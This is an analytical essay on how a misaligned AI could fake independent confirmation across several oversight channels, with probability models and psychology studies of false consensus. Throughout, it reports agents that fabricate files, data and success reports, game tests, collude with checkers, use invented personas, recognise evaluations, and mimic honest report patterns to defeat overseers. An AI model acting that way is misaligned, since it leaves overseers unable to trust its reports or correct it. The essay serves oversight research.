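# Coordinated multi-channel deception as a threat to human oversight of AI

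## What independent confirmation is and how it could be faked

Independent confirmation is agreement about a claim between sources whose errors have no shared cause. An editor relies on it when asking for two sources for a story, and so does an auditor who writes to the bank instead of reading the client's copy of the statement. One source may be mistaken or lying, but two unconnected sources are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. This reasoning fails if the sources are connected. If two witnesses both heard the story from the same man, for example, one witness's account doesn't confirm the other's.

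An overseer is a person or institution that decides whether to trust, approve, correct or stop an AI system. Overseers also check claims by comparing evidence from several channels, such as a log, a test result, a second model's review or a phone call. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues something its developers and users did not intend, might be able to supply or shape all of that evidence, so that a false claim appears independently confirmed.

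Researchers have no settled name for this threat. It can be described as multi-channel deception, which means arranging for two or more channels to support the same falsehood while they appear independent. Both the number of channels and their apparent independence matter, because a falsehood told through one channel is an ordinary lie, and agreement between channels won't persuade an overseer who can see that they are connected.

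### Why overseers compare reports

Overseers compare reports because they cannot read most of the work. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By October the share had reached 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

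Anthropic relies partly on an automated Claude reviewer, which reads proposed code changes before they merge. When Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The tool is useful, but it means that one of the reviews comes from the same family of models that writes most of the code.

Consider a case close to this everyday practice. An AI system has written a software update, and an overseer must approve it before it goes live. The update runs to thousands of lines, of which the overseer will read few. Four confirmations arrive:

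- The system reports that the update fixes the fault and changes nothing else.
- The automated tests pass.
- An AI checker, meaning an AI model that reviews another system's work, finds no problems.
- A colleague writes that she has looked at the update and is happy with it.

Suppose the claim is false, and the update also switches off part of the company's monitoring. Each of the four confirmations may depend on the system that wrote the update. The system wrote the report and may have written the tests. The checker read the system's comments along with the code, and may be a copy of the same model. The colleague may have read only the report, or the colleague's message may come from an account that the system controls. How much the four confirmations should raise the overseer's confidence in the claim depends on how likely they are to fail together, which has to be calculated.

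### Who can write to each channel

The usual channels differ a good deal in who can change what they carry.

| Channel | What reaches the overseer | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own account | A final report, or answers to questions | The system |
| Logs | A record of commands, file changes and messages | The logging software, and anyone with permission to edit the files |
| Automated tests | Pass or fail | Whoever writes the tests, and whoever writes the code they run |
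| AI checker | A verdict with reasons | The checker, and indirectly the author of the text it reads |
| Messages from colleagues | An email, chat message or call | The colleague, and anyone who holds or imitates the account |
| Outside evaluator | An assessment | The evaluator, and indirectly the developer who supplies information and access |
| Physical inspection | What a person sees on the spot | The inspector, and anyone who can rearrange the scene |

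An AI system's own account of its work is the easiest evidence to fake. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks that broken tools or missing files made impossible. They counted a case as deceptive when the final report would pass as a success but the record of the agent's actions would not. With the file-reading tool disabled, the models failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of cases on average. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, they fabricated the file in 45% of cases, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. Telling three models not to guess and to report anomalies lowered their concealment rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

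These agents produced the false report and the fabricated file without being told to deceive. The file matters more than the report, because a careful user who opened the folder to check the report would find the file and count it as a second piece of evidence, although the same agent had made up both.

Deployed systems have done similar things. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of real-world incidents, describes a coding agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard bug, then fabricated data to make the fix appear to work. It also describes how the chatbot Grok, over several months, told users about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist. Grok described these other channels through the chat window, the only channel those users had in front of them.

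A coding system often has permission to change the tests that check its work, so they are less objective than they look. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that forces its tests to pass instead of completing the task. Logs have a related weakness because they record what a program prints, and whoever writes the program can decide what that is.

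An AI system can influence an AI checker without having access to it, because the checker reads what the system wrote. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studied one agent arguing its case to a second agent, which had to approve or refuse. The second agent approved in 27% of the transcripts that contained no false claim, and in 40% to 44% of those that did. The first agent chose when to lie, so the lies may not account for the whole gap.

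Checkers also miss defects that nobody has hidden. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers took six valid files of evidence about computer networks and made 24 altered versions, each with one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a monitoring summary passed off as raw device output. Two AI verifiers accepted all 24, while a simple rule-based program, which the researchers had written for exactly those kinds of defect, rejected them all. One of the verifiers ran on a "mini" model, and stronger checkers might do better.

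Outside evaluators are less independent than they look. Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that regulators, deployers and users depend heavily on what developers disclose. A system that misleads its developer can therefore mislead all of them at once, when people at the developer honestly report what they believe.

Physical inspection is the hardest channel for an AI system to manipulate from inside a computer, but a system that controls machinery can change the physical objects an inspector sees.

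### Sensors that all show a safe room

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the best-known earlier statement of the worry, starts from that possibility. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's many mechanisms. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

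Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting video looks just as good. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, because it searches for actions that produce a reassuring video, and faking one is a way to do that.

The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps watching each other, so that it is hard to tamper with all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but do not rely on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system and they want methods that work in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Their first objection is weaker for an overseer who must decide something today, since a defence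 that works against existing systems is worth having even if a later system will defeat it.

They would rather get the system to reveal what it already knows. If it predicted the video correctly, then it in some sense "knows" that the camera will be showing a false picture. But it is hard to train the system to answer honestly, because people can mark its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a system that states what is true scores no better than one that states what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the person would be fooled. The system's answer about its sensors may then falsely confirm what the video shows.

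Roger and colleagues turned the scenario into a testable problem they called measurement tampering, which is the nearest established term. In their simplest version, the vault is a short program that checks how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, all three checks are favourable even though the diamond is gone, because a rock as hard as a diamond satisfies the hardness check and altered code returns favourable results for the other two.

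Another version uses stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target. An auditor checks the result by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In one story, the system plans to forge a bank website with a valid security certificate, send a deceptive email to lead the auditor to it, and invent transaction records. A call to the bank would expose the deception, unless the auditor took the phone number from the forged site.

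The researchers then tried to detect the tampering from the internal workings of a model trained to predict the measurements. One method learned from cases in which the measurements disagreed, on the reasoning that disagreement means the tampering was incomplete. It did best on the stories, but still much worse than a detector trained on the true answers.

Measurement tampering covers most of what multi-channel deception involves. Multi-channel deception also includes channels that are people, institutions or other AI systems, which an overseer is more inclined to treat as independent.

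### What the deceiver needs

Let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let *m*ᵢ be 1 if channel *i* confirms the claim and 0 if it does not. The deceiver needs every channel that the overseer requires for approval to confirm a false claim, so that *y* = 0 but *m*ᵢ = 1 on each of those channels. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. A real positive has the same measurements but a true claim, so an overseer who sees only the measurements cannot tell the two apart.

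The falsehood has to be specific and lead to a particular decision. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects: a system sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. In the software example, the belief is that the update changes nothing else, the action is approval, and the benefit is weaker monitoring. The definition doesn't require intention, so it could cover a system that had merely learned which outputs win approval as well as one with a plan.

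A deceiver controls a channel if it can write, alter or block what the channel carries. How many channels it must control depends on the overseer's rule. If a single objection stops the update, all four confirmations must be favourable; if three are enough, the deceiver can leave the hardest channel alone. It can also ignore any channel that cannot detect the falsehood. For example, tests that never run the monitoring code will pass without tampering, whatever the update does to that code. So if all four confirmations are required, the deceiver must control every channel that could detect the falsehood. A channel that cannot detect it is better for the deceiver than one it has to control, because there is no forgery for anyone to discover.

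To fake independent confirmation, an AI must know which channels the overseer will consult, what each can detect, and what an ordinary set of honest reports looks like. This is why unannounced checks are valuable. Duan and colleagues call the ability to tell a test from real use a necessary precondition for gaming evaluations, and note that three leading developers have seen models remark, in their written reasoning, on being tested. Noticing a test is easier than predicting what it contains. In 2023, Roger and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could predict how overseers would test them, but possible that much more powerful ones could.

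The deceiver may also have to maintain the falsehood after approval. If the approved action is irreversible, the falsehood only has to hold until the overseer approves it. But a company can withdraw a software update, so a false account of one has to survive audits, user complaints and any engineer who later opens the file. *AI Deception* uses the term "sustained deception" for a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth over time. With each extra week, the overseer may receive evidence through a channel that the deceiver did not prepare for.

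### Three sources of false agreement

An overseer who receives four matching reports on a false claim may be facing any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

One system may be posing as several parties. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which studied networks that guard against faulty members by consulting many members. A single member with many identities can control a large share of such a network and defeat the safeguard. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried something similar in July 2026, using invented people to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. In the update example, the colleague's account would belong to the system. The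 remedy is to establish who is behind each message.

Establishing the checker's identity does not prevent collusion, which is cooperation between AI systems that their overseers did not intend and that works against the overseers' aims. A colluding checker is a separate system, but it approves the update knowing what the update does. The two systems need some way to coordinate. Duan and colleagues mention messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and systems with similar aims might need less communication than that. To prevent collusion, an overseer would have to cut off contact between the systems or give one of them a reason to report the other.

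The remaining possibility is that honest channels share an error, with no deceiver involved. In an example from Roger and colleagues, a function that should add two numbers is checked with two tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The function instead doubles the first number and ignores the second, so it passes both tests but is wrong whenever the two numbers differ. More tests that add a number to itself would also pass, while a test with two different numbers would expose the error. A misaligned system that noticed such a gap could write code to exploit it, and so obtain false confirmations without tampering with the tests.

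## How much weight agreement carries when sources may share a cause

When an overseer receives four matching reports that a software update is safe, how much more confident the overseer should become depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of receiving all four reports if the update is safe, divided by the probability of receiving all four if it is not. A ratio of 10 means the reports are ten times as probable if the update is safe, while a ratio of 1 means they should not change the overseer's confidence.

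The overseer needs a starting estimate to turn the likelihood ratio into a probability. Suppose one update in ten is unsafe. The odds that an update is safe are then 9 to 1 before any checks, and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 makes them 90 to 1, so the chance that the update is unsafe is about 1.1%.

### Four confirmations, with and without a deceiver

Suppose each channel reports "safe" with probability *p* = 0.95 if the update is safe and *q* = 0.10 if it is not. These figures are illustrative, and real channels would differ from one another. A single "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.

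If the channels are independent, their probabilities multiply. All *n* channels report "safe" with probability *p*ⁿ for a safe update and *q*ⁿ for an unsafe one, so:

likelihood ratio = *p*ⁿ / *q*ⁿ

For four channels this is 0.8145 / 0.0001, or about 8,145. The odds that the update is safe rise to about 73,000 to 1.

Now suppose that, if the update is unsafe, there is a probability *c* that one deceiver controls every channel and makes them all report "safe". Otherwise nobody interferes, and the channels make their usual independent errors. The chance of *n* false confirmations becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ. If nobody tampers with the reports on safe updates, the numerator stays the same:

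likelihood ratio = *p*ⁿ / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ)

With *c* = 0.05, the denominator is 0.050095 and the ratio is about 16.3. A one-in-twenty chance of a deceiver therefore makes the four confirmations weaker evidence than two independent ones, which would have a ratio of about 90.

Of 1,000 updates, 900 are safe, and about 733 of those receive four confirmations. Of the 100 unsafe updates, the deceiver gets five fully confirmed. The other 95 face honest channels, which would all be wrong about once in 10,000 times, so almost none of them pass. The overseer ends up with about 738 fully confirmed updates, of which five are unsafe, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the deceiver.

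Agreement carries more weight if the deceiver cannot control one of the channels. For example, the colleague might read the code herself and tell the overseer in person what she found. Even when the deceiver controls the other three channels, all four agree on a wrong answer only if the colleague also makes a mistake, which happens 10% of the time. The denominator falls to 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.005095, and the ratio returns to about 160.

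| Situation | Likelihood ratio of four confirmations | Chance that the update is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All four channels independent | 8,145 | 0.0014% (1 in 73,000) |
| 5% chance that a deceiver controls all four | 16.3 | 0.68% (1 in 147) |
| 5% chance that a deceiver controls three, but never the fourth | 160 | 0.07% (1 in 1,440) |

The colleague's reading helps this much only if it could reveal the fault. If she would approve the update 95% of the time whether or not it was safe, her report would have a ratio of 1, and the total would be 16.8.

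### The 1/*c* limit

The numerator of the formula is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The denominator cannot fall below *c*, no matter how small *q*ⁿ becomes. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/*c*, no matter how many channels the overseer adds.

With *c* = 0.05, the limit is 20. An overseer who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the update is safe can reach at most 180 to 1, which leaves a 0.55% chance that it is unsafe. More accurate channels don't raise the limit, which would still be 20 even if honest channels never missed a fault.

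The formula also shows how low *c* must be to meet a given risk limit. An overseer who wants the chance of an unsafe update to be no more than 1 in 10,000 needs a ratio of at least 1,111, so *c* must be below 0.09%. If the overseer can't justify a figure that low, no number of controllable channels will be enough.

A shared fault sets the same kind of limit when nobody is lying. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that checks whether a large number is prime, as some encryption systems require. Each round of the test wrongly accepts a non-prime number with probability at most 1/4, so *k* rounds should have an error rate of at most 4⁻ᵏ. Designers repeat the test until this rate is below 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could change one bit of the program so that it accepts every number. The paper puts the chance of such an error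 at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Running more rounds cannot reduce that risk, because every round uses the same damaged program. The remedy is to reduce *c* by using memory that detects its own errors. Even a simple check ten times a second would bring the error rate down to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

*c* is the share of unsafe updates that involve deception, not the share of all updates. Suppose one update in 1,000 is unsafe and has an author who controls every channel. If 10% of updates are unsafe, *c* is 1%. If better engineering then cuts the unsafe share to 1%, *c* rises to 10%, although deception is no more common than before. Each update is now less likely to be unsafe before the overseer checks it, but confirmations reduce the risk by less, and the lowest achievable risk stays at about one in 1,000.

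### When unanimity weakens the case

With *c* = 0.05, the likelihood ratio peaks at three channels and then falls.

| Channels, all reporting "safe" | Ratio if independent | Ratio if *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 90 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 857 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 8,145 | 16.3 |
| 10 | about 6 billion | 12.0 |

The ratio falls because honest channels sometimes raise false alarms. Four honest channels all approve a safe update 81% of the time, and ten do so only 60% of the time, but a deceiver who controls all ten can make them approve every time. Once three channels agree, it is already unlikely that all of them made an honest mistake. Another approval reduces that chance only a little, and it makes it slightly less likely that the channels are honest. With 59 unanimous channels, the ratio drops below 1, and the agreement becomes evidence that the update is unsafe.

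The exact peak depends on the assumed error rates. If honest channels raised false alarms only 1% of the time, four approvals would carry slightly more weight than three (19.2 against 19.0). Either way, the overseer gains almost nothing from approvals after the first few.

Gunn and colleagues found the same effect in police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick out the culprit from a line of people. In earlier experiments, witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time when the culprit was present, and picked somebody 80% of the time when the culprit was absent. If those wrong picks are spread randomly across a line of six people, an innocent suspect has a 13.3% chance of being picked. The researchers then added a small chance that the parade is biased, for example because only the suspect matches the description. In a biased parade, every witness has a 90% chance of choosing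 the suspect, guilty or not.

The model starts from a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty. If 1% of identity parades are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls as more agree. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses, and ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The model is simplified, since it treats each parade as either fair or heavily biased and assumes that a biased parade affects every witness. Even so, it shows that a very rare shared fault can still matter.

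Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea. Twenty-three judges tried most capital crimes, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. In the identity-parade model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave guilt barely more likely than innocence. Gunn and colleagues caution that the judges talked to each other, so their votes were not independent even in a fair trial.

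A little disagreement can be more reassuring than unanimous approval, but only if a deceiver would not plant it. In the update example, three approvals and one objection have a ratio of about 50, against 16.3 for four approvals, because a deceiver in control would have suppressed the objection. The overseer should still read the objection. If a deceiver knows this and copies the usual pattern of honest reports, including the usual share of false alarms, the ratio for three approvals and one objection drops to about 14. The 1/*c* limit then applies to every pattern of reports, because each one is at least *c* times as probable for an unsafe update as for a safe one. A rule against unanimity is therefore useful against accidental bias, but it gives little protection from a deceiver who knows the rule.

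### Two measures of dependence

Reliability engineers met this problem in backup equipment. A plant may install four pumps so that it can lose three, but one flood can stop all four. Their simplest measure is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the components together. If each component fails with probability *Q*, then:

chance that all *n* fail = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ

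Under this model, if four channels each wrongly approve an unsafe update 10% of the time and a tenth of those errors have a shared cause, all four fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. The term β*Q* plays the same role as *c*. In the example with *c* = 0.05, each channel wrongly approves 14.5% of unsafe updates once the deceiver is included, and β is about 0.34. Nuclear risk assessments mostly use more detailed models, because a shared cause may disable only some of the components.

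Another measure converts dependent sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation *r*. The average of the estimates has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

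*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7 independent ones. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand sources with this correlation would be worth less than 3.4 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such bounds in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they tend to be "remarkably low". Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and estimated that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

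The effective number of independent channels is suited to ordinary, frequent errors, but it can barely change when there is a small chance of a deceiver controlling every channel. If *c* is 0.001 in the update example, the likelihood ratio of four approvals falls from 8,145 to about 740, because most of the cases in which all four channels are wrong are the rare ones in which a deceiver controls them all. The correlation between two channels' false approvals is still only 0.009, which an overseer would reasonably ignore, and the four channels appear to be worth 3.9 independent ones. An overseer worried about deception needs to estimate how often all the channels fail together, and the average correlation between pairs is a poor guide to that.

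### The independence condition in Condorcet's theorem

The best-known argument for trusting agreement is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. Each member must have the same probability of being right, greater than one half. Members must also be right or wrong independently, so that learning whether some are right does not change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of a group of 101 about 98%.

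Keeping the members apart doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence. In the update example, the system's description of its code could mislead both the AI checker and the colleague.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, state that votes are independent only if the fact in question, such as the defendant's guilt, is their latest common cause, with nothing shared between that fact and the individual judgments. They argue that in courtrooms, and in many expert panels, a shared body of evidence comes between the two. The members then vote on what the evidence suggests, and more votes cannot correct for misleading evidence.

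A natural repair is to require only that votes be independent given everything the voters share, including the evidence. This makes independence more plausible, but the theorem then requires each voter to be right more than half the time for every possible body of evidence. That is hard to believe when the evidence might come from witnesses who seem honest but are lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension" between the two conditions.

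A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence and assumes only that voters are competent more often than not. Accuracy still rises with group size, but only towards the probability that the shared evidence points to the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If shared evidence misleads voters in 5% of cases and helps them in the rest, even an enormous majority will be right only 95% of the time. Condorcet's reasoning therefore supports adding reviewers who examine different evidence much more strongly than it supports adding reviewers who read the same file.

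### Can past performance reveal *c*?

An overseer could object that *c* need not be a guess. A company that has approved thousands of updates can count how often every channel was wrong together and use that rate.

Even with honest record-keeping, showing that *c* is small takes a lot of data. If an event has never happened in *N* trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*N*. Only unsafe updates count as trials here, because *c* applies only to them. A record of 1,000 updates, of which 100 were unsafe, would show only that *c* is below about 3%. To get below the 0.09% needed for a risk of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 3,300 unsafe updates, or 33,000 updates in all if the same share were unsafe. It would also need to know which updates were unsafe, but an unsafe update that passed every channel is recorded as a success unless somebody later discovers the fault.

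The harder problem is that a deceiver may choose when to deceive. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, so even a person with hostile motives benefits from giving accurate information for a while. Such a person lies when the gain outweighs the value of being trusted later.

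An honest system and a patient deceiver waiting for one important update would both produce the same clean record on a thousand minor updates. The record is equally probable under either hypothesis (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives the overseer no reason to favour the honest one. It does rule out careless or impatient deceivers and remains a good guide to ordinary errors, but it cannot put an upper limit on *c* for the important update.

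A model's behaviour can change with the stakes even if the model doesn't plan the change. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that models' attitudes to risk were inconsistent across hypothetical bets of different sizes. It warns that a trial in which a model manages $1,000 may not predict how it would handle someone's retirement savings.

The overseer could instead stage important-looking updates as tests. A patient deceiver that mistook a test for a real update would reveal itself, so the test's value depends on whether the system can recognise it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of AI conversations and tasks into tests and real use. Given one test record and one record of real use, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.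 Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

This measured ability, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task. But some evidence suggests that recognition affects behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. The overseer also cannot assume that a model that never mentions a test has failed to recognise it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that the rate at which models mention being tested may not be a reliable measure of their awareness.

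High-stakes tests are especially hard to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model with enough awareness of its situation could therefore suspect from the task alone that it is being tested, however realistic the setting.

Tests still have some value if the system sometimes fails to recognise them. If it mistakes one test in ten for real use, and deceives whenever it believes the opportunity is real, then 1,000 clean tests provide about as much evidence as 100 that it could not recognise, and would put *c* below about 3%. But the overseer has to estimate how often the system is fooled, and if newer models keep getting better at spotting tests, an estimate from an older model will be too high for a newer one.

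Evidence about access is more reliable than evidence about conduct. An overseer can find out who is able to write to each channel, and the answers apply to the important update as well as to the minor ones, provided the permissions stay the same and the system has not found a way around them. The answers are useful even if they leave some doubt. In the update example, if there is a 10% chance that a deceiver who controls the other three channels has also reached the colleague, the likelihood ratio falls from 160 to about 85. That is still five times what it would be if the deceiver were certain to reach her.

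## How people judge agreement between sources

Finding out who can write to each channel helps only if the overseer then gives connected reports less weight. Psychologists and economists have found that many people don't do this, even when they have noticed that the reports share a source, although clear and simple information about the connection helps.

Harkins and Petty (1981) found that three people who gave three arguments between them were more persuasive than one person who gave all three. Psychologists call this the multiple-source effect. In a 1987 follow-up, Harkins and Petty found that the advantage depended on people believing the sources were independent. Collins (2011) summarizes the two papers as showing that multiple sources are especially influential to the extent that people perceive them as diverse. A deceiver who can make one source look like three may therefore get the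 same benefit.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found in six experiments that when one member of a group repeated an opinion, it seemed more widespread in the group, even to people who knew that only one person was expressing it. They concluded that a familiar opinion comes to mind easily, and people mistake this ease for popularity. The experiments measured how common the opinion seemed, not whether people believed it. In *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues found that repeating claims in eyewitness accounts also increased belief in them, but that the number of witnesses did not add to this. Their finding is in tension with the multiple-source effect, but a single deceiver can exploit either effect.

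### One expert cited four times

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people can distinguish a true consensus, where several reports rest on different original sources, from a false consensus, where they all rest on the same one.

In the first experiment, 240 American participants in three equal groups read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. The third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

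The second group answered like the first. True consensus raised agreement by 15 points over the third group, and false consensus raised it by 13. If people counted original sources, the second group should have answered like the third, since both had heard from one expert on each side. The participants had noticed the repeated name. They did much better than chance when asked afterwards which experts the articles had cited, and the pattern was the same among those who identified every source correctly.

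Four more experiments, each with 240 new participants, varied the material or the procedure. Each figure below is how many points higher agreement was than in the group that read one article on each side.

| Experiment | True consensus | False consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| 2. Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| 3. As 1, but participants named the sources before giving their rating | +14 | +11 |
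| 4. As 1, counting only participants who had just said true consensus was more believable | +20 | +14 |
| 5. News articles about a bear on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

The experiment with student essays removed a reasonable defence of the participants in the first experiment. Journalists are supposed to choose their experts carefully, so four journalists who all rely on one expert have, in a sense, vouched for that expert four times. Students writing an essay about Swedish tax have no expertise in choosing sources. The essays also contained the same six facts in every condition, so extra information cannot explain why the false consensus was convincing.

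The claim that people fall for false consensus just after rejecting it comes from the fourth experiment. Before reading anything, participants compared articles that each cited a different source with articles that all cited the same one. Half said the different sources were more believable, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the single source. Among the half who gave the expected answer, the gap between true and false consensus was 6 points and not statistically significant. But that comparison involved only 79 people, a sample that would usually miss a real difference of that size. These participants may have discounted the repeated source a little, but they did not discount it fully, because it still raised their agreement by 14 points.

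Participants in the third experiment also discounted false consensus somewhat. When Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group, false consensus was less convincing than true consensus, though still more convincing than no consensus. They repeated the experiment and got the same result.

People did much better in the bear experiment. The sources were students who said that a bear was or was not on campus, and in the false-consensus condition only one student claimed to have seen it. Participants gave the repeated sighting almost no extra weight. Four articles about one sighting obviously contain only one sighting, whereas four articles that cite one economist might reflect four separate judgments that the economist is right.

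### When people do tell the difference

Saoirse Connor Desai and her team suspected that participants were undervaluing true consensus. Four economists may all use the same data and methods, in which case their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes their test. The team repeated the tax-policy experiment and found the same illusion, then added a condition in which they told readers of the true consensus that its sources had used different data and methods. With that information, people found true consensus more convincing than false consensus.

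The team then showed 200 people invented Twitter posts about an election in a fictional country. Some saw several news outlets cite the same opinion poll, while others saw them cite different polls, with a clear statement that the pollsters had worked independently. The independent polls were again more convincing, but participants did not completely discount the repeated poll. A further experiment with 365 people found the same pattern, whether the posts came from news outlets or individuals.

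This remedy raises confidence in sources that really are independent. It protects less against forged agreement, because the statements about independence in these experiments were true. A deceiver who controls four channels can falsely claim that each used its own data and methods, and the experiments provide no evidence that readers would be harder to convince.

More repetition can make a shared source easier to recognise. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues pointed out that participants in earlier studies had usually seen only three or four supporting reports. The researchers showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one post for and one against. Three more rounds each added three posts to the same side, bringing its total to ten. For some people every post on that side cited a new expert,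 and for others they all cited the same one.

After four supporting posts, confidence had risen by about the same amount in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same expert again. The final sample had 132 participants. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts opposing the crops, produced the same pattern.

An overseer who receives four confirmations of a software update is in the range where people made no distinction. The later improvement was also limited, because people stopped gaining confidence in the repeated expert but kept the confidence they already had. The researchers excluded participants who badly misremembered the experts' names, so the results describe people who had noticed who was being cited.

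People differ widely in whether they find independent agreement more persuasive than agreement based on shared sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), Alister and colleagues asked 78 American adults to judge 60 real claims, with mock social media posts in which people disagreed, agreed independently, or agreed on the basis of shared sources. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus. Independent agreement was slightly more persuasive on average, but Connor Desai and colleagues report that this difference came from the 23% of participants who consistently preferred it.

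People may also know which source they should consult but fail to act on the difference. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked 465 members of the public to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that a forensic expert, Eric, had concluded was arson. Participants could choose a second report from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or from Jimmy, who had not. Most preferred Jimmy, but when both men came from different companies from Eric and looked at different evidence, many thought the two reports equally valuable.

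Participants then read both reports. Although they had preferred the independent investigator, his report did not change their belief in arson any more than the other one did. The study's design may partly explain this, since everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine not having seen it. Still, an overseer who asks for an independent review also needs to give it more weight.

### Double counting when accuracy pays

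In most of these experiments, participants gave opinions on questions with no agreed answer, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong they were. Economists have studied a version of the problem that has a correct answer. They use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping reports as if each were entirely new.

Suppose four people estimate a quantity. The first measures 20, and the other three each measure 8. Before reporting, each of those three averages their own figure with the first person's, so the four reports are 20, 14, 14 and 14. The reports average 15.5, but anyone who knows how they were produced can work out the original measurements, which average 11. The average of the reports is too high because the first person's measurement is included in all four.

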